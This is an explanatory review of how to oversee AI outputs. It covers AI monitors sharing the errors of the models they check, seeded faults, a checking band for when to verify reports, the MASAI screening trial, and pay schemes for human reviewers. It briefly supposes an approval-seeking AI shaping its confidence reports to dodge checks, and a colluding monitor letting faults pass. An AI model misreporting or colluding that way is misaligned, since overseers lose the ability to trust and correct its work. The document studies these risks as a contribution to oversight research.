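independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. When they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence would have predicted 99.99%. The panel as a whole scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counts any departure from the human majority as an error, so the models may look worse here than they would on questions with a definite answer.

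Other tests also suggest that models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is worth 3.51 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right.

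The evidence closest to the overseer's problem comes from models that check their own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge, in a fresh context, whether each answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Some of that could be general leniency, so they also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own.

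These ratios may not carry over from medical images, but they can be applied to the running example. If a monitor misses 30% of faults made by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 would raise its miss rate on its own faults to about 50%, the second row of the table. An odds ratio of 8.53 would raise it to 79%, so the monitor would catch only 21% of the faults, well short of the 37% it needs.

### A different model

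Using a monitor from another company removes only a little of the overlap in errors. In the regressions of Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on one leaderboard, and 7 on the other, than similar models from different companies. These differences are small compared with the average agreement rates of 60% and 42%.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second model catches errors that the first one misses, using documents and code with 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. In the first run, a new Claude session, which we can treat as a stand-in for the AI's own report, found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. GPT-5.4 therefore caught 29 of the 94 errors that Claude missed, or 31%, compared with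 43% of all the errors. A second Claude session caught only 8 of the 94.

So the different model added much more than a repeat of the same one. Together Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, when about 96 would be expected if they had missed errors independently. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. They found 76 of the 145 errors where both pairs could be compared, against 82 for the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The study also has a single author, nobody checked its automatic matching by hand, and its Claude records could not be compared with the raw output. The first Claude run also found unusually many errors, while the other two found only 37 and 29.

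Software engineers have known since the 1980s that separately written programs can share errors. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Ghanem also describes two preprints that repeat the idea with AI-written code. In one, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible with independent errors.

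### Different evidence

Ghanem lists six things that an AI and its monitor can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, verification method, and the standard the monitor uses to judge the work. Using a monitor from a different vendor changes the training procedure and part of the model lineage, but training data usually overlaps between vendors.

Changing the monitoring method can reduce shared errors further. For example, a program that detects memory errors while software runs doesn't rely on a language model's assumptions about what code normally looks like. Ghanem's reservation is that such tools find only the kinds of fault they were built to find, and can't recognise an authorisation rule that is wrong only because the owner intended a different one. Any check that compares the work with the specification will also miss a mistake in the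 specification itself.

What the monitor reads also matters. The coding agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests but pushed its changes to the wrong branch. A monitor that opened the pull request would see that the change was missing, but one that read the agent's test log would see the same 225 passes the report was based on. The agent's written reasoning might not help either, because it would contain the same mistake if the agent believed it had used the right branch. Reasoning is more promising for detecting faults that an AI knows about but leaves out of its report.

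Amin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to look for new kinds of evidence. In their model, a source that draws more cues at random from the same pool becomes more accurate, but the person already has about the same share of its cues as before. This overlap can change if the source gains access to a new sensor or a different set of records, or if the person starts looking at different evidence.

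Hiding the AI's answer from the monitor does not seem to be enough to prevent shared errors. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the medical questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. A narrower test worked better. The model first identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. A fresh session of the same model, which sees neither answer, then reports that detail, and the verdict depends on its report.

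In a trial of this idea, the test overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. A refined version lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how it gathered and used the evidence. For an overseer, the overturned right answers are additional false alarms, which could outweigh the gain if most outputs are sound.

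### Seeded faults and measures of independence

Ghanem proposes to measure independence directly. Let b(x) be the probability that the AI makes a fault on task x, and t(x) the probability that the monitor misses it. If the two are independent on any given task, the overall probability that a fault gets through is

E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is an average over tasks and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The AI makes faults on 5% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, and the monitor misses 10% and 50% of the faults respectively. The averages are 20% and 30%, and multiplying them suggests that 6% of outputs will contain an undetected fault. The true figure is 9%, because most of the faults are on hard tasks.

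The coincident-failure ratio, ρ, is the true figure divided by the figure that independence predicts. Here it is 1.5. Ghanem points out that it can also be calculated as the monitor's miss rate on the AI's own faults divided by its miss rate on faults planted independently of the AI. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio above 1 means the monitor is more likely to miss this AI's faults than other faults.

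Seeded faults are useful because the overseer knows where they are, but alone they supply only the denominator of the ratio. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a monitor can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss many of the errors a particular AI tends to make, so any measurement has to include the AI's own errors.

The same work treats the chance of a miss as varying from fault to fault, which means repeated checks can catch fewer faults than the average miss rate suggests. If a monitor has a 30% chance of missing every fault, two independent runs will both miss 9% of them. If it instead always misses one fifth of the faults and has a 12.5% chance of missing each of the rest, the average is still 30%, but two runs will both miss about 21%, and no number of runs can bring this below 20%.

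Even ρ can mislead an overseer who also reads the AI's report. In the second row of the table, the monitor misses 30% of the AI's faults overall. If it also misses 30% of seeded faults, ρ is 1 and the pair appears independent. But the monitor misses 50% of the faults that the AI reports as sound, and the ratio for those faults alone is 1.67.

The overseer can estimate the relevant rate by planting faults, asking the AI to report on the altered outputs, and running the monitor on those the AI calls sound. However, planted faults may be easier to find than the AI's own. The overseer can instead thoroughly examine a sample of real outputs that the AI called sound and the monitor passed. In the running example, 5% of these are faulty if the errors are independent and 8.1% if the monitor catches only half of the misreported faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (in a one-sided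 test at the 5% significance level), the overseer would need to examine about 370 outputs.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) looks for dependence in cases where several models fail in the same way. It gives more weight to shared failures on easy tasks because they are less likely to be coincidence. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ separately for each type of fault and recalculating it whenever either model changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives similar advice, because the wrong outputs of stronger models pass a fixed check more often.

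For human monitors, Ghanem suggests tracking how many seeded faults they catch over time, comparing how often they override the AI with how often it is known to be wrong, and recording how many reach a judgement before seeing the AI's, which may influence them. These are proposals, and Ghanem reports no new experiment. One hypothesis Ghanem leaves open is that measured overlap in training data and model lineage predicts ρ better than the vendor's name does.

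These measures share no agreed definition of independence. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem how to formally define independence so that oversight methods relying on independent AI models work as intended. For a single decision with fixed error rates, the overseer does not need full conditional independence. After the AI reports "sound", the value of a check depends only on the posterior after that report, the payoffs, and how often the monitor flags misreported faults and outputs the AI has correctly called sound. AISI raises the problem in the context of collusion, where a monitor might choose to let a fault pass, and rates measured in the past may not show whether it will.

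### When a correlated monitor is still worth having

A correlated monitor can be well worth using. The one that catches half of the misreported faults adds 0.164 per check, less than half the value of an independent monitor. With H = 9, the miss rate on misreported faults could rise from 30% to 63% before the check lost all its value.

The tolerance shrinks as the loss from a mistake grows. If accepting a faulty output loses 12 instead of 9, the monitor must catch more than 52.5% of misreported faults to be useful. The monitor that catches half is worth nothing, because the threshold rises to 0.923, just above the true posterior of 0.919. An overseer who still believed the posterior was 0.95 would accept the unflagged outputs and lose 0.041 on average for every output the AI called sound.

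## Deciding whether to check after reading the report

A check takes time, perhaps ten minutes of a radiologist's day or a programmer's afternoon. After reading the AI's report, an overseer can accept the output, reject it, or check it and then decide. If the AI is non-strategic, the choice depends on the posterior probability that the output is correct, given the report. Checking is best when that probability is too high to reject the output outright but too low to accept it without a check.

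### The checking band

Call the posterior after the report q and the cost of a check c. The monitor misses a share m of faulty outputs and flags a share f of sound ones. As before, rejecting yields 0 and accepting straight away yields qG − (1 − q)H on average. If the overseer checks and accepts only when there is no flag, the average payoff is

q(1 − f)G − (1 − q)mH − c

The first term is the gain from sound outputs that pass the check, and the second is the loss from faulty ones that the monitor misses. Checking beats rejecting when this payoff is above zero, and it beats accepting when the payoff is above qG − (1 − q)H. Solving both conditions for q gives the band:

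(mH + c) / [(1 − f)G + mH] < q < [(1 − m)H − c] / [fG + (1 − m)H]

In the running example, G = 1, H = 9, m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, so a free check can change the decision when q is between 2.7/3.6 = 0.75 and 6.3/6.4 = 0.984. If q is below this range, the posterior stays under the trust threshold of 0.90 even after a clean result, and if q is above it, the posterior stays over the threshold even after a flag.

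A cost narrows the band from both sides. The check is worth most when q is exactly at the trust threshold, where accepting and rejecting are equally good. Its value there is

(1 − m − f) × GH/(G + H)

which is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If a check costs more than that, no report can make it worth buying.

If the monitor shares the AI's errors and catches only half of the faulty outputs that the AI reports as sound, m is 0.5 after a report of "sound", and the band is narrower at every cost.

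| Cost of a check | Band for the original monitor | Band if the monitor catches half of misreported faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 to 0.984 | 0.833 to 0.978 |
| 0.1 | 0.778 to 0.969 | 0.852 to 0.957 |
| 0.3 | 0.833 to 0.938 | 0.889 to 0.913 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 to 0.906 | None |

After the report "sound", q is 0.864. If a check costs 0.3, an overseer should therefore run the original monitor's check, but should reject the output without a check if only the weaker monitor is available.

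### What reading the report first saves

Of the 1,000 outputs in the running example, the AI calls 120 faulty. Their posterior is 0.333, well below the band, so the overseer can reject them without a check. With a cost of 0.1 per check, the other 880 are inside the band, and the overseer checks them. This costs 88, compared with 100 for checking everything. The overseer accepts the same 720 outputs either way, so skipping 12% of the checks loses nothing and raises the net gain from 0.260 to 0.272 per output.

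A more detailed report can increase the net gain further. Suppose the AI divides the 880 outputs into 303 that it is "very sure" about, of which 3 are faulty, and 577 that it is "fairly sure" about, of which 117 are faulty. The posterior probabilities that an output is sound are then 0.990 and 0.797. The overseer now accepts the first group unchecked and checks only the second, for a net gain of 0.313 per output. About three quarters of the improvement comes from running fewer checks, and the rest comes from avoiding false alarms. The monitor would have flagged 30 of the 300 sound outputs in the "very sure" group, and the loss from rejecting those would have outweighed the gain from catching two of the three faults.

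### An AI score that sets the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a similar rule in breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

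Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report on detection and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. They found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the standard group. The number of false positives was similar, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the standard group.

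The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, because the number of cancers found at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out an increase of 20% or more, as the trial aimed to do, but doesn't show whether the rate fell. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both.

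These results fit the idea that a second reading adds little when the AI's score and the first reader agree. They don't test that idea in isolation, because the trial also changed how radiologists read. Radiologists could see the scores, which may have affected how carefully they looked, and after their own first look they could display the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. They may have found some or all of the extra cancers because of those marks. The reduction in readings, by contrast, comes almost entirely from the routing rule.

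The trial was also more cautious than the band. At least one radiologist read the images even when the score was lowest, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. A high score didn't automatically lead to a recall either. The system labelled about the top 1% of examinations "extra-high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues caution that the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall relatively few women.

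### Choosing which parts of a case to check

Many outputs are too large to check in full, so the overseer also has to decide which parts the monitor should check. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with several factors. An AI scores all of them, a person scores only a few, and a statistical model combines the scores to predict the final judgement.

Tan and colleagues measure prediction error by its square. If the relationships are linear and the person looks at the same factors in every case, the value of asking about a single factor is

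(predictive relevance)² × residual uncertainty

Residual uncertainty is the variance in the person's score that the AI's score doesn't explain. Predictive relevance is how much the prediction moves for each unit of that unexplained part. The value of asking about a factor is its relevance squared times its residual uncertainty. Suppose factor A has a relevance of 1 and a residual uncertainty of 0.5, while factor B has a relevance of 0.5 and a residual uncertainty of 4. The value is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the person should ask about B, even though A matters more per unit.

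The rule may not require a check even when the AI and the person disagree widely. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, the model can subtract two points, and a person has nothing to add. But a person still has to find all of the variation in rigour if the AI gives almost every case the same rigour score, even though the AI's average may be right.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They divided reviewing into ten aspects and tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a scale of 1 to 10. When they asked GPT-5-mini for a score directly, it was off by about 1.87 points on average. It also recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. A model fitted to its ten aspect scores was off by about 0.70. Adding human scores for three aspects lowered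 the error to 0.475, slightly below the 0.481 from using all ten human scores without the AI. With two other language models, the error with three human aspects was within 0.013 of the error with all ten human scores.

The choice of aspects mattered a great deal. When people checked two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement with the AI gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 higher than the rule did. Choosing by relevance alone was often worse than choosing at random. With three aspects, the rule picked the same ones for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. The saving therefore came from knowing where the AI is generally weak. Versions of the rule that adapted to the AI's scores on each paper did slightly worse, so the test does not support choosing aspects paper by paper.

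No reviewer worked under the rule in this test. A language model extracted the "human" scores from existing reviews, and the same reviews supplied the overall scores to be predicted. When Tan and colleagues predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects recovered 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 93.5% to 97.8% for the same reviewers' scores. They don't claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer who comments on three aspects still has to read the paper.

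The rule can also miss rare problems. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and the extracted scores hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which factors a person must always examine. For the same reason, an overseer of coding agents might put security on that list.

### Escalation when the question is a rate

Besides deciding what to do with each output, an organisation may want to know how often its AI produces faulty work. Ham and colleagues work out which reports a person should follow up to estimate that rate at the lowest cost. They separate the evidence the AI's report provides about each item from the evidence a human label adds once the report is known.

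Their simulations illustrate this with the task of deciding whether 10% or 20% of items are positive, which we can take to mean faulty. The AI labels 80% of faulty items and 80% of sound ones correctly, so it reports "faulty" 26% of the time if the true rate is 10% and 32% of the time if it is 20%. Those figures are close, so a single report is weak evidence of the rate. If a person then examines an item that the AI called faulty, they will confirm the fault 31% of the time under the lower rate and 50% under the higher one. If the AI called the item sound, they will find a fault 2.7% of the time under the lower rate and 5.9% under the higher one.

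The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures these differences as amounts of evidence. If the true rate is 20%, one AI report provides 0.009 units on average. A human label adds 0.080 after the report "faulty" but only 0.014 after "sound". Ham and colleagues prove that the total evidence is the sum of the evidence from the reports and the labels, and that a person with limited time should follow up reports in decreasing order of how much evidence a label would add. In this example, labelling only the items that the AI calls faulty requires 32% of the labels and provides 78% of the evidence that labelling every item would.

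Their procedure, SCALE, applies this in sequence:

1. It sends the next item either to the AI or directly to a person.
2. If the AI reports first, the procedure may also send the item to a person, with a probability that depends on the report.
3. After each answer, it updates a running likelihood ratio between the two rates.
4. It stops when the ratio is high or low enough to meet the chosen error limits. If the items run out first, a test of fixed size settles the question.

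Ham and colleagues prove that the cost of this procedure approaches the lowest possible cost as the error limits become stricter. In their simulations, it cost up to 36% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper, when they varied the price of a human label, and up to 39% less when they tightened the error limits. The savings are largest at intermediate prices, because the procedure relies mostly on people when human labels are cheap and mostly on the AI when they are very expensive.

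An overseer deciding about single outputs would often do the opposite. With these rates, an item that the AI calls faulty is sound with a probability of only 0.50 to 0.69. In the running example that is below the band, so the overseer would reject it unchecked. A free check could change the decision for items that the AI calls sound, which have a probability of 0.94 to 0.97 of being sound. The most useful checks for decisions can therefore be the least useful for measuring the fault rate. Checks made only for decisions also give the overseer a selected sample for estimating error rates. Ham and colleagues note that statisticians have known since the 1980s that such estimates are biased unless the analysis corrects for how the cases were selected.

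### Spreading a limited oversight budget

An overseer with a fixed number of reviewers may have no price for each check. The band still works if c is the value of spending the review time on another output instead. The overseer can raise c until the reviewers have time to check every output inside the band.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, plans at an earlier stage, before there is a report on any particular output. The problem is to decide how much work of each type to hand to an AI under review. Let σ be the AI's success rate on a type of task and α the amount of that work delegated under review. Azevedo minimises the total burden of oversight, where each type contributes

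α² / √(σ(1 − σ))

while requiring the delegated work to produce a set amount of success, counted as the sum of ασ. The square means that concentrating work on one type is expensive. Setting the extra burden proportional to the extra success gives the solution:

α ∝ σ√(σ(1 − σ))

This is largest at σ = 0.75. Task types where the AI usually fails get little delegated work because they produce few successes. Those where it almost always succeeds also get less, on the reasoning that reviewing them rarely turns up an error.

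The peak at 0.75 comes from the assumed burden, not the losses from faults, so it stays there whether a fault loses twice or two thousand times what a success gains. In the band model, a check is most valuable at H/(G + H), which moves towards 1 as faults become more harmful. The two don't contradict each other, because Azevedo's rule allocates work and the band allocates checks. But an overseer has little reason to treat 0.75 as a target when faults are very harmful.

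Azevedo's capacity test is easier to use. If reviewers repair every fault they catch, the share of outputs they must review to reach a quality target is at least

(target − σ) / [(1 − σ) × catch rate]

If the target is 80%, the success rate is 55% and the catch rate is 65%, reviewers must examine at least 85% of outputs. In the running example, reviewers would need to examine 71% of outputs to reach 90%. Reviewing every output would reach only 94%, so no schedule of checks could meet a 95% target.

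This test assumes that reviewers choose outputs at random, but they can do better by reading the AI's reports. Suppose they start with the 120 outputs that the AI calls faulty. These contain 80 faults, of which the reviewers will repair 56. To reach 90%, they need another 44 repairs from the remaining 880 outputs, which takes about 461 more reviews, for a total of 581 instead of 714. The band sent no checks to the outputs that the AI calls faulty, but here they come first because a flag now leads to a repair instead of a rejection.

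The evidence for Azevedo's framework comes mainly from simulations built on its own assumptions, including a fixed catch rate and an AI that doesn't adapt to its reviewers. Azevedo also didn't compare the framework with strong alternatives from fields such as queueing theory or software testing.

### Calibration and stable error rates

To use the band, an overseer needs an accurate posterior for each report. Suppose an update makes the AI in the running example say "very sure" more readily, so the label now covers 300 sound outputs and 18 faulty ones instead of 3. The true posterior falls to 0.943, which is inside the band for a checking cost of 0.1. An overseer who still believes it is 0.990 accepts all 318 outputs unchecked, for a gain of 138. Checking them would have gained about 190 after costs.

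Overconfidence loses more at the upper edge of the band than at the lower one. At the upper edge, an overconfident report leads the overseer to skip the check, which loses 0.064 per output for each percentage point by which the true posterior falls below the edge. At the lower edge, it leads the overseer to run a check and then trust a clean result too much, which loses 0.036 per point. An AI that was seeking approval and knew the rule could aim its reports just above the upper edge.

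Routine checks would not warn the overseer in this example, because the rule exempts the "very sure" group from them. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random fraction of cases a full human review, whatever the AI reports. The overseer would need to examine about 75 "very sure" outputs thoroughly to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the fault rate from 1% to 5.7%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

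Software updates can change scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of an AI system for mammograms. The newer one gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. Installing the update would therefore change who got a second reading at a clinic that sent only examinations with the top score to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers (those that screening had missed), so most of these would have gone to a single reader under the MASAI rule. In MASAI, the developers had calibrated the system to place about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2% scored 10.

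The monitor's error rates can change too. The advantage in cancer detection grew from about 20% among the first 80,000 women in MASAI to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the interim difference was not statistically significant, so chance is another possible explanation.

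Successful checking can also hide a weak AI, which Azevedo calls masking. In the running example, 80% of the AI's outputs are sound, but if reviewers check all of them and repair the faults they catch, 94% of the delivered outputs are sound. An overseer who took 0.94 as the prior would calculate a posterior of 0.961 after the report "sound". If a check costs 0.2, this posterior is above the band where checking is worthwhile, so the overseer would stop checking and accept everything the AI called sound. The true posterior is still 0.864, so each acceptance would lose 0.36 on average, whereas a check would gain 0.209 after its cost. Azevedo proposes recording the quality of outputs before and after correction, and using only the figure from before correction to decide how far to trust the AI.

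## How the AI's report changes a human check

The checking band takes the monitor's error rates as fixed. This is reasonable for a program that runs the same tests on every output, but a human reviewer decides how hard to look, often after reading the AI's report. A reviewer who reads that the AI is "very sure" may spend two minutes on a file instead of ten and miss more faults. The report can therefore change how well the reviewer checks the output, as well as how likely the output seemed to be correct before the check.

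### Advice that stops an investigation

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 routine outputs, 90% of them sound, and makes the final decision on each. The payoffs and the check's error rates are the same as in the running example, and each check takes effort that the reviewer values at 0.3. Without a report from the AI, the reviewer checks everything, because 0.90 is within the range where checking is the best choice given that effort (0.833 to 0.938). The reviewer accepts 810 sound outputs and 30 faulty ones, which is worth 810 − 9 × 30 = 540.

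Now an AI labels the outputs before the reviewer sees them. It is "very sure" about 400, of which 20 are faulty, and "fairly sure" about 600, of which 80 are faulty. The posterior probability that a "very sure" output is sound is 0.95, which is above the band, so the reviewer accepts all 400 unchecked. The posterior for the other 600 is 0.867, so the reviewer checks them. In total the reviewer accepts 848 sound outputs and 44 faulty ones. These decisions are worth 452, which is 88 less than before, even though the labels were informative and the reviewer interpreted them correctly.

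The reviewer is still better off, because skipping 400 checks saves 120 in effort. If the organisation pays for that effort at the same rate, it is better off too. If it cares only about the decisions, the report has left it worse off. A report that better separated faulty outputs from sound ones would reverse the loss. With 4 faulty outputs in the "very sure" group and 96 in the other, the decisions would be worth about 554.

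Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this effect in general. They separate the quality of the final decision from the effort of reaching it. Advice changes a person's starting belief, which determines how much they investigate. For each starting belief, one can calculate the average quality of the final decision after the person investigates as much as seems worthwhile. If the curve of average quality against starting belief is convex (its slope never decreases), no advice can lower the average quality of decisions. If the curve isn't convex, some advice with only two possible signals will lower it.

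When there are only two states, such as sound and faulty, Chen and colleagues prove that the curve is always convex, so advice never does harm. Their proof assumes that people can gather any amount of information, with effort equal to the expected reduction in their uncertainty. The example above breaks that assumption because its check is all or nothing and takes the same effort whatever the reviewer already believes. At the top of the band, the reviewer switches from a full check to none, and the quality of the decisions drops suddenly.

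With three possible states, AI advice can make decisions worse even under the paper's assumption about the effort of investigating. In its example, 10% of patients have a severe condition, 30% have a mild one, and 60% have one that makes treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 respectively. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. The decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and the effort of investigating reduces that by 0.244, leaving 0.120. An AI then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, and stops investigating the others, because the remaining gain of at most 1 per mild case doesn't justify the effort. The decisions are now worth about 18% less, because patients with the mild condition no longer get treatment. The doctor is still better off, since the value after effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

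Chen and colleagues also show that wherever harmful advice exists, there is a way to make it steadily more informative that worsens decisions before improving them. Making advice easier to interpret can also worsen decisions. These proofs show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. In another of their examples, a triage problem with four categories, the loss is less than 1%. An organisation could look for the effect by recording how many follow-up tests and searches people do with and without the AI, as the paper recommends.

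### Paying people to look for rare faults

The reviewer in these examples wants good decisions and weighs them against effort, but a hired reviewer may care only about pay. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied how a firm can motivate such a reviewer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their result, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI's failures become rarer, the firm has to pay more to keep people looking for them.

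Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). If the firm pays R for each correct final output, the reviewer increases effort until

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra pay from a little more effort, and the right side is its extra cost. Effort affects the outcome only when the AI is wrong, so the extra pay shrinks along with p. To keep effort constant, R has to grow in proportion to 1/p.

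Suppose a reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e) = e, and that this effort costs the reviewer c(e) = e²/2 per output. If the firm wants the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per output, however often the AI is wrong. But the pay needed to motivate that effort rises steeply as the AI's errors become rarer.

| AI's fault rate | Bonus for each correct output | Average pay per output |
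|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 2% | 25 | 24.75 |
| 0.2% | 250 | 249.75 |

Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI is usually right on those items too. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on the accuracy of final outputs must grow without limit as p falls, although under more elaborate schemes it might grow more slowly than 1/p.

A confident report creates the same problem for a single output. In the version of the running example where the AI separates "very sure" from "fairly sure", 1% of the "very sure" outputs are faulty, compared with 13.6% of all the outputs the AI calls sound. With the same effort functions, the bonus would have to be about 50 for the "very sure" outputs, compared with 3.7 if the AI just said "sound".

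The result depends on two restrictions. Pay can never be negative, so the firm can't fine a reviewer for missing a fault. Pay also depends only on whether the final output is correct, not on whether the AI got it wrong first. If the firm instead paid a bounty only for corrected faults, it would pay 0.25 per output on average at any fault rate. But at a fault rate of 0.2%, the bounty would be 250, paid on one output in a thousand, which is a weak incentive for anyone who dislikes risk.

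Yin and colleagues propose that the firm deliberately corrupt a small share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct, which makes bonuses less rare. If the firm plants errors in 5% of outputs, a bonus of 10 is enough to motivate a risk-neutral reviewer to catch half of them. The average payment is again 0.25 per output, and it no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

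Seeded faults, described earlier as a way to measure whether a monitor's errors are independent of the AI's, also give reviewers a reason to look for errors. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary ones. The firm can plant errors by altering the AI's outputs or by reusing old AI mistakes that people have corrected. Old mistakes look more natural, but the supply is limited. Neither method guarantees that reviewers will search for a kind of fault that has never come up before.

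Without such a scheme, according to Wharton, a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI, drop the reviewers and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon find that predictable weaknesses in an AI help, since people can then concentrate on outputs where errors are common. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a related effect in a model of investment projects, where a better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking.

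### Workers who can delegate the task

In many jobs, the person who checks the AI's work could also have done the task alone. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker with three options: do the task alone, delegate it to an AI and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. In their model, a small difference in skill can change which option is best, so two workers with similar skill can behave very differently.

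With the default numbers in their illustration, an employer can lose when a worker delegates to an AI. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while a failure loses the worker 6 and the employer 12. The employer's payoff also falls by 30% of the value of the worker's effort. Suppose doing the task takes effort worth 2.5, and the worker would find only 17% of the AI's errors even at full effort. Working alone is worth 2.0 to this worker and delegating without verification is worth 3.1, so the worker delegates. The success rate falls to 65%, and the employer's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

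A worker who could find up to 67% of the errors would choose to verify. The success rate would then be about 80%, and the employer's payoff about 8.5.

Improving the AI can make the poor verifier's work worse. If the task takes effort worth only 1, working alone yields 3.5, so the worker doesn't use an AI with a 65% success rate. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating yields 3.8, so the worker delegates and the success rate of the work drops from 75% to 70%. This can happen even when the worker has no mistaken beliefs about the AI. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI leads to even more delegation, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misjudgements affect effort as AI systems improve.

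Huang and colleagues show how the model could be fitted to data using one clinician's readings from Collab-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 diagnostic labels right in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. The clinician also spent about a third less time per case when using the AI. This is consistent with a worker accepting lower accuracy to save effort, but the drop from 44.7% to 39.5% is only two cases, and Huang and colleagues don't present the exercise as a test of the model.

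*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models delegation to AI by many users as a prisoner's dilemma. Delegating may suit each user, but if everyone does it without enough verification, the shared standards for what counts as reliable information decline. Everyone would be better off if all verified more, but each user gains by leaving that work to others.

The remedies differ between the two models. In the model of Huang and colleagues, an employer can give the worker a larger share of the gain from success or, if the employer can observe verification, pay for it directly. In Hila's model, the loss extends beyond any one employer, so Hila proposes better communication and institutional norms that commit users to verifying.

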